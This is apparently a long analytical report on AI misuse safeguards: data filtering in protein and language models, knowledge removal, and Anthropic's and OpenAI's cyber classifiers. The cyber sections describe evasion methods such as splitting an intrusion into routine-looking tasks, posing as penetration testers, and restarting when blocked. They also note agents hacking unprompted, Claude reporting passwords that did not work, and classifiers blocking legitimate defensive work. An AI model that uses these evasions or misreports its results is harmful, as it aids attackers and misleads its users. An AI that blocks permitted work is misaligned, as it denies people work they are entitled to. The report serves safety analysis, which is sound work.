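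To measure what a filter removes, researchers need the same model with and without it. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions trained protein models both ways for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, released in October 2026. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and gave every model the same amount of training. Their filters ranged from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

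The team measured how well each model filled in hidden parts of a protein. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training entries and the widest removed 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, these filters raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and 0.161, which means the models gave the correct component about 10% and 15% less probability on average. The loss on other proteins changed by less than 0.01. The widest filter removed about 42 times as much data as the narrowest and had about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins.

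Removing all viral proteins from the training data worsened predictions of mutation effects only in larger models. The average correlation between predicted and measured effects fell by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million, with no significant change in smaller models. As with language models, filtering mattered more as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved on viral proteins much faster than the filtered ones did.

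These averages hide large differences between viruses. Most of the loss came from a single family, the one the unfiltered models performed best on. It was also the only family where the team could be confident that the filter had made predictions of mutation effects worse. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had reduced a model's ability on every virus it removed.

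Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time, and most of the data needed is public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The team estimates that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

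Filtering some viral families out of a model's training data had little effect on how well it predicted the others, so a filter does almost nothing about a dangerous virus from a family that nobody thought to exclude. The same result means that if a developer does exclude the right family, the model won't easily work out that family's proteins from what it knows of other viruses.

This seems to conflict with BioRiskEval, where Evo 2 learned about excluded viruses from their relatives. The results probably differ because viruses in the same family resemble each other much more than viruses in different families do. The models also differ, since Evo 2 learns from DNA and the other model from proteins. If family resemblance is the explanation, a filter has to remove a whole family to be of much use, because a model can learn about the most dangerous members from the relatives left in its training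 data.

The team trained each model only once and used a single design. Their tests measure a model's performance on viral proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into an estimate of the risk of harm.

### Can AI design a wholly new pathogen?

How much the gap in these safeguards matters depends on how new an AI-designed hazard could be, and scientists disagree about this. In War on the Rocks, a bioengineer who studies how viruses move between species describes two extreme positions. Some people expect AI to become more intelligent than any human and invent a virus far worse than anything in nature. Some biologists think designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do. He considers Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience with AI and synthetic virus design, too dismissive.

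He argues that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But he thinks they can't invent a virus from scratch.

The best evidence for both halves of that view comes from a Stanford project that trained a model to design whole viruses, using training data that left out viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes. About 5% of the designs the team tried were viable, and each of those was at least 92% identical to a known virus. Turning the designs into working viruses also took a lot of skilled human labour.

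The argument that this limit won't last rests on success rates. According to the bioengineer, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. If each design works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*chance that at least one of n designs works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A team that tests 20 designs has a 2% chance of getting at least one that works at the 2022 success rate, about a 64% chance at the Stanford project's 5% rate, and is almost certain to get one at the 2025 rate. These figures assume that each design succeeds or fails independently, which is generous because similar designs tend to fail for the same reason. A higher success rate is also weak evidence that a model can design viruses unlike those in nature, since it could become very reliable at producing close relatives of known viruses and still fail at anything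 more different.

The 92% figure is therefore the most important one to track, although it comes from one project, on viruses that infect bacteria. As long as designs for whole viruses stay that close to known ones, DNA screening should still recognise most of them as relatives of a listed virus, provided the original is on the list. The Microsoft study suggests that single proteins can differ much more in sequence from their originals and keep the same predicted shape, so software that compares sequences is more likely to miss a redesigned toxin than a redesigned virus.

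## Can either safeguard limit general reasoning and research ability?

Most of the help a model could give with a new hazard would be ordinary research work, such as planning experiments, writing software to run the instruments, checking whether a result is due to chance, and comparing it with published results. Models do this work in every field of science, and neither safeguard has an obvious way to withhold it from one kind of project.

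### Abilities that belong to no subject

Suppose a user asks a model whether 14 successes in 40 trials is reliably better than 6 in 40. The calculation is the same for seeds, advertisements or a weapon, and the question doesn't indicate which is being tested. Its wording therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, like the question about a failing cell culture. But statistics questions come from students, accountants, football analysts and many others, whereas questions about failing cultures come mostly from biologists. The odds that any one person asking about statistics is an attacker are therefore much lower, and blocking the question would burden far more people.

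A data filter has a similar difficulty, because it has to find the text that teaches an ability. Text that teaches planning appears in many kinds of writing, including recipes, court judgments, repair manuals and detective novels. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text containing medical knowledge as a proxy for their real target, text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages improve an ability without mentioning the subject, and nearly all the passages useful for planning or logical reasoning would be of this kind.

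Coding is a partial exception, because program code is easy to spot in training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, which contains no program code, with an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages. The two scored similarly on language understanding and numeracy. But when given sample programs and asked to write new ones in Python, models trained on the old text did far worse than models trained on modern text. The only correct programs from the old-text models were one line long or small changes to the samples. A developer could therefore make a model that reads and counts well but barely codes, though it would be no use to programmers.

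### Could a model work out what a filter removed?

A model with strong general ability might also work out the removed knowledge for itself. The inventors of existing dangerous technologies worked them out from general science when no document described them. In the online discussion of Jerry Wei's post about filtering at Anthropic, one participant argued that a sufficiently intelligent model could do the same without searching the web. If so, safety would depend on the model declining to help.

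The people who first worked out the missing knowledge had laboratories, colleagues and years of failed experiments to learn from. Their success shows that someone can recover it, but much of their work took place in the laboratory. The argument that a model could do the same is therefore weaker for a chatbot reasoning by itself than for an agent that can run experiments and see the results.

Another participant doubted that reasoning could easily replace memory, and expected a model to find it disproportionately harder to invent something when the whole pattern is missing from its training. A simple calculation shows why this could be true, and also why it might not stay true. Suppose reaching an answer takes *k* steps, with *b* plausible options at each step and only one of them right. Then

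*combinations to try without feedback = bᵏ*

*options to try with feedback after every step = b × k*, at most

If a problem has six steps with ten options each, someone who finds out only at the end whether the answer works may have to try a million combinations. A better understanding of the surrounding science might rule out all but two options at each step, which leaves 64 combinations. Feedback helps about as much, because a person who can check each step needs at most 60 tries even with all ten options open. A model that has memorized the answer can give it without any search. Real problems are messier than this example, but small improvements in judgement or in access to experiments could plausibly make a hopeless search easy.

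GPT-2's training data contained scattered French phrases, so its French doesn't prove that models can pick up skills absent from their training data, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Talkie's Python is a better example, because its training data dates from before 1931, when Python didn't exist. In one test the prompt included a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the inverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. The models had sample programs to imitate and 100 attempts at each problem, and they improved slowly but steadily with size.

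### Experiments on rediscovery

The closest test of this dispute so far uses computer science. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. One example is Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each model then tried programming problems whose time limits required a method about as fast as the suppressed one. It could run code, and after a failed attempt a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong.

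The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model, even though each model had 128 attempts at every one. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as easier, but none of the six it rates as harder. Zhao and colleagues also tested a model with its parameters unchanged, only preventing it from writing words connected with the algorithm's name. They report that success still fell by 19–39%. Some of what looks like reasoning in these models apparently begins with recalling the method's name.

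Step-by-step hints that described the method in ordinary language closed most of the gap. The models could still write the code once someone explained the idea, much as O'Brien's filtered models could answer biology questions when given the abstract. For an attacker with a search engine, finding a page that explains the idea may therefore matter more than inventing it.

Unlearning leaves traces of the removed knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues treat the models' success rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent. But that limit applies to small models. The two Qwen models are the same size, yet the one that reasons at length before answering succeeded more than four times as often without hints. A much larger model that reasons for longer could do better still. However, algorithms are a favourable case for rediscovery because a computer can check a program in seconds,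 while testing a biological idea may take weeks of lab work.

A cleaner test would use a model that had never read about the discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Levine and colleagues suggest asking models like talkie for inventions that came after their training text, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. Their post doesn't report any results from this test.

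Researchers would also have to show that the discovery was missing from the training data. Talkie's text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930, yet the model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses mixed into their old books, and they still find it challenging to remove every leak. A dangerous subject has a much vaguer boundary than a date, so a filtered model that seemed to invent something might have been trained on a document about it that the filter missed.

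Other researchers have designed tests for ordinary models. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, and *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Models trained on accounts of these discoveries may recognise them even when reworded. The useful experiment for knowledge removal would be to train a large model without a harmless field, such as the medicine that Rathi and Radford filtered out, then give it tools and plenty of time to reconstruct results from that field. No such experiment seems to have been published.

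Filtering might still help a topic classifier even if a capable model could reconstruct what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford expect such a model to reason at length about the subject instead of recalling the answer, which gives the classifier much more text to judge. This only works on a hosted service that checks the model's reasoning. With an open-weight model, the extra reasoning takes the user some computing time but alerts nobody.

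### Research that agents already run

The calculation about steps and options suggests that feedback from experiments could matter as much as intelligence. The best-documented example in biology is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in Boston where robots do most of the handling. GPT-5's task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This common method makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. The test protein was a harmless one that glows green.

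GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and the model then analysed the results and designed the next batch. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 different mixtures. With additional runs, the project tested about 36,000. The best mixture made protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

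For the first three of its six rounds, GPT-5 had no access to the internet or to the paper that reported the $698 result. From its own knowledge and the early data, it suggested several of the ingredients critical to that paper's savings. The paper came out only six days before GPT-5 did, so the model had almost certainly not seen it in training. This is a small real case of a model working out a result it hadn't read, although it had presumably read much of the biochemistry behind it.

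The "autonomous lab" still relied on people. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures the robots followed, prepared and loaded the materials, and adjusted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. Halfway through, they also improved the cell extract and the DNA. In the next round performance jumped, but GPT-5 also got a computer, web access, more data and the earlier paper, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

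The 40% figure also includes savings that GPT-5 apparently didn't make. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture, and the project's standard procedure fixed both at lower amounts than the earlier team had used. GPT-5 could only vary the other ingredients. It found combinations that gave a high yield with less of the expensive materials, which is a useful contribution but narrower than the 40% figure suggests. The result also may not carry over to other products. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in visible amounts.

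OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that people had to oversee the procedures and materials handling, and that such results may have implications for biosecurity. In OpenAI's later simulated test, GPT-6.2 Astra did some of the work that Ginkgo's staff had done in that study, but agents still struggle to choose the next step in an open-ended project.

### Which steps a biology classifier would recognise

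The Ginkgo project is harmless, but it shows where the subject appears in a long piece of research:

| Step | Who did it | What a biology classifier could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Propose ingredients and search the literature | GPT-5 | Biological materials and the subject of the papers |
| Lay out the experiments for the robots | GPT-5 | Ingredient names in a list of volumes and positions |
| Write the robots' procedures and prepare materials | Ginkgo staff | Nothing, since the model wasn't involved |
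| Analyse the yields | GPT-5 | Little besides numbers and codes |
| Explain the results and suggest new ideas | GPT-5 | Biochemical reasoning in plain words |

A classifier given the whole project would easily recognise it as biology. Fable's classifiers still send most biology research tasks to a weaker model, and would probably have sent this one too. They would have been triggered by the names and the biochemistry, since the statistics and data handling are much the same as those a bakery would use to compare recipes. Researchers have also found that individually harmless answers can add up to harmful help.

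When a request reveals a restricted subject, falling back to a weaker model withholds the stronger model's reasoning as well as its facts. Knowledge removal can't do this, because a model without virology knowledge still reasons equally well about everything else in the request. Withholding reasoning is a classifier's main advantage for limiting general research ability, but it works only on requests that reveal their subject.

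Partial coverage can still greatly reduce a project's chance of success. Suppose a project needs ten pieces of analysis, all of which must be right, and six of them mention the restricted subject. The stronger model gets each piece right 90% of the time and the weaker one 70% (these numbers are invented). With the stronger model throughout, the chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. Falling back to the weaker model on the six reduces it to about 8%, and falling back on all ten would reduce it to about 3%. But a specialist who can do those six as well as the stronger model keeps the full 35%, because the stronger model still helps with the other four.

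### Whether hazardous ability can be separated from general ability

The design of GRAM, the method with deletable modules, helps explain why Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be inseparable from general knowledge. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses everything it already knows to predict the text, and the virology module mostly learns what that general knowledge doesn't cover. Deleting the module removes only what the module learned. If ordinary biochemistry and good reasoning already get a model most of the way to an answer, the module holds little of what the model needs, and deleting it provides little protection.

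The measurements so far look better for knowledge removal than this argument suggests. In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off made a bigger difference in larger models. If larger models could fill in the missing knowledge from their general ability, the difference should have shrunk. But these tests measure next-token prediction, which gives a model little chance to work anything out. The difference between the two Qwen models suggests that time to reason can matter a great deal, so a fairer test would let the model think, use tools and check its answers with the module off.

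Some knowledge and skills are probably more entangled than others with the rest of what a model can do. A developer could remove the name of an obscure supplier with little effect on other abilities, because it has few connections to anything else the model knows. By contrast, recognizing when a surprising result comes from a faulty instrument is useful in every science, and a model can learn to do it from almost any of them. For an ability like this, the developer's remaining choices apply to the whole model, mainly who may use it and whether to publish its weights.

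## Do the answers differ for cyberattacks?

A cyberattack takes place in software, so a model that can run programs can carry out much of the attack itself and usually gets quick feedback on whether an attempt worked. In biology the model mostly advises a person, who still has to obtain materials and learn to handle them.

Attackers still need to get into the target, avoid notice, and make use of what they steal. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated company network with weak security, and the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. But it started inside the network, which nobody was defending. As of June 2026, no model the institute had tested could complete a whole attack on a similar network with basic protections added.

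The dual-use problem is also worse than in biology. Programmers must find a security flaw before they can repair it, and they search for it the same way an attacker would. Security staff also write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission. But defenders can often repair a flaw soon after finding it, so they have more to gain from a capable model. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that there is limited time to get these tools to defenders before advanced offensive abilities become widely available.

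### What Anthropic's cyber classifiers withhold

Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers use the probe-then-classifier design that Anthropic developed for weapons questions. Anthropic weighted their training data towards long tasks done by agents, because it thinks these tasks make large-scale abuse possible. The rules cover writing exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network. When the classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

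Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, without the cyber safeguards, so comparing it with Opus 4.8 shows roughly how much the classifiers withhold:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| Progress towards exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 40% | 78% |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software unaided and getting at least partway to an exploit | 18.2% | 32.4% |
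| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.8% |

Anthropic doesn't publish separate scores for Fable 5. It says the classifiers fired consistently in all of its cyber tests and passed the requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable's performance is "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8. In another set of tests, the classifiers blocked requests instead, and Fable made no progress. Neither set of tests included attempts to evade the safeguards.

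The gap is widest for building exploits, where the stronger model adds most. But a low success rate protects less in software than it would in a laboratory, because trying again is cheap. If each attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of producing a working exploit, ten attempts would give

*1 − (1 − 0.088)¹⁰ ≈ 60%*

Real attempts are not independent, since a model may always succeed with a few easy flaws and always fail with the rest. An attacker who can choose among flaws would still do better than 8.8%. Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards, but they are much weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could break a task into smaller pieces and start again when blocked. It completed 57% of a set of fairly simple tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

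Anthropic now sends Fable's blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but in November 2026 it still sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of attempts on the Firefox test. Sending blocked cyber requests to Opus 5 would give users much of the capability that the classifiers withhold, though Anthropic hasn't said that this is why it kept Opus 4.8.

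People who attacked the classifiers had some success. Participants in a public competition made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They completed two of the simpler tasks but found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute did better against Fable itself. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they sometimes got it through several steps of a cyberattack, but in that time they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous effort by leading experts. That is a modest claim, since some attackers could make money by breaking them.

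A partial success may also be more useful to an attacker here than in biology. A novice making a biological weapon needs good answers for months, which is why Anthropic's biology tests focus on universal jailbreaks. But a cyberattacker can copy one working exploit and use it against everyone who runs the same software until they patch it.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Fable 5's first cyber classifiers blocked a lot of defensive work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine tasks, including incident response and basic forensics, went to Opus 4.8 instead. This suggests that the classifiers were detecting cybersecurity as a topic rather than judging whether a request was malicious, although the evidence is one expert's early testing.

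With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began allowing everyone to search source code, the form programmers write and read, for flaws. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies distribute. Defenders usually have their own source code, but attackers often have only the compiled program. A request to search a compiled program is therefore more likely to come from an attacker than a request to search source code, so blocking it affects fewer honest users for each attacker it stops. The block will still affect some honest users, such as researchers who study malicious software.

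Test results support separating discovery from exploitation. In one Anthropic test, models searched open-source software for flaws without any hints. Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%, so the stronger model was no better at finding flaws. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a classifier can focus on blocking exploitation and allow discovery, which would give attackers little that they couldn't get from Opus 5.

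The restrictions have continued to narrow. Help Net Security reported in November that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and writing exploits, so authorised professional testers have to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI has used fallback for cyber requests too. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's monitors rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2.

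GPT-6 Astra needed tighter limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

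The public version of Astra reviews code for security and writes fixes, but it refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and account monitoring. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear to be about security.

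OpenAI gives more capable versions to customers it has vetted. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to some members of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised offensive testing. Mehraj, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If that figure covers all 948, each cost about $1,300, so an attacker with similar access would not need a state's budget.

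These limits all concern harmful users, but companies also worry about models that hack without being asked. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model on 30 November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. A classifier that looks for malicious requests may help little with this problem, because the user's request can be innocent.

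### What the 2025 espionage campaign shows about purpose and task size

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known case of an AI agent carrying out an attack. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

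The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked routine on its own. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, investigated, and closed the accounts. Claude had nothing like Fable's cyber classifiers then. Even Opus 4.6, which came out the following year, had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests.

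Lying about purpose works well in cybersecurity because real penetration testers often ask for help breaking into systems, so an attacker who claims to be one sounds legitimate. A classifier that restricts offensive work as a topic works the same whether or not the claim is true. Fable's classifiers would probably have flagged much of this campaign whatever the attackers said, but they also block real testers.

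Dividing an intrusion into small tasks can also hide it from a classifier that doesn't see the tasks together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 users of a coding agent is breaking into a network, and that such a person is twice as likely as an ordinary programmer to request each task. One task raises the odds that a user is an intruder only to about 1 in 5,000. If ten tasks were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise them to about 1 in 10.

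However, the combined evidence doesn't show whether the intrusion is authorised. A penetration tester asks for the same ten tasks as an attacker, so the evidence separates both from ordinary programmers but not from each other. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the target's owner agreed to the test.

Tests of Fable's classifiers support the point about task size. 10a Labs, a company that tried to get the model to write ransomware, found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one step by the agent. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, so the classifiers usually flagged it early. But a task that needs only a dozen turns might finish before it is flagged.

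Attackers can also spread the pieces of an attack over separate conversations. Anthropic now keeps data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for business customers who don't let Anthropic store their conversations. The tool looks for misuse across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

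Outside experts criticised Anthropic's account of the campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that it contained none of the technical traces other organisations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that such studies serve companies that want regulation to hold back open models.

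The lack of technical detail is the most serious of these objections, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The campaign also relied mostly on widely available tools, and Anthropic didn't measure how the attackers would have done without Claude. The campaign shows how malicious work can look harmless in small pieces better than it shows how much uplift Claude provided.

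### Can a developer remove cyber skill and keep coding?

Removing hazardous knowledge would have done little against a campaign that used public tools, because an agent that can program can read the tools' manuals. Knowledge removal therefore has to target the skill of carrying out cyberattacks, and there is little evidence that it can remove that skill while leaving a model good at coding.

Deleting GRAM's cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting security text, but Anthropic didn't report testing whether it also became worse at finding flaws in programs.

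Unlearning studies mostly use WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge. *AGT^AO* (2026) describes a method that lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on this test while its score in college computer science stayed at about the original level, 51.0 compared with 50.0. Another method in the same comparison cut the computer science score to 15.0, worse than guessing. Keeping the computer science score is an improvement, but a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model can still write a program or an exploit. The knowledge may also come back, as it did when researchers retrained a model treated with RMU. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, 2026), knowledge is hard to remove because it is spread across a model's parameters and entangled with other knowledge.

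Knowledge that helps with cyberattacks is especially hard to separate from ordinary programming knowledge, because many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. For example, a program may accept more text than it has reserved memory for, so that the extra text overwrites something else in memory. Programming textbooks warn against this mistake, and public code collections contain thousands of fixes for it. A model that has learned to avoid it in its own code can probably recognise it in someone else's. Filtering out articles about hacking would leave these warnings and fixes in place, and filtering them out too would produce a model that writes less secure programs, which would also help attackers.

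An agent can also recover missing knowledge by experiment. It can run a program, see it crash and try something else. Small models in Zhao and colleagues' study tested their attempts to reinvent algorithms in a similar way, and they recovered most of the easier algorithms but none of the harder ones. Ordinary programming skill may therefore let an agent rediscover simpler attacks well before sophisticated ones.

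Developers might be able to withhold a model's ability to build exploits while keeping its ability to find flaws. Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as the Mythos models but turns far fewer of them into full exploits, so being able to find flaws does not automatically bring the ability to exploit them. But the Mythos models' advantage could also come from stronger general reasoning, in which case there would be no separate body of exploit knowledge to remove.

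According to The Indian Express, Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored somewhat lower on the company's own security test than a similar version trained without the removal. The test covers both finding and exploiting flaws, so we can't tell from the lower score which skill declined more.

Anthropic has tried something similar with AI development skills. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. The company told Help Net Security that performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5 and that agentic coding didn't suffer. This suggests that a developer can hold back a narrow technical skill without weakening coding in general. But Anthropic prevented an improvement rather than removing an existing ability, and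 outsiders can't test whether retraining would undo the limit because they don't have the weights.

Classifiers can withhold much more, as the Firefox scores show, but only from people who use a hosted model. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. This complaint will become stronger as open models improve, because an attacker with a good enough open model doesn't need one guarded by a classifier, while a defender who prefers the best hosted model has to work within its restrictions.
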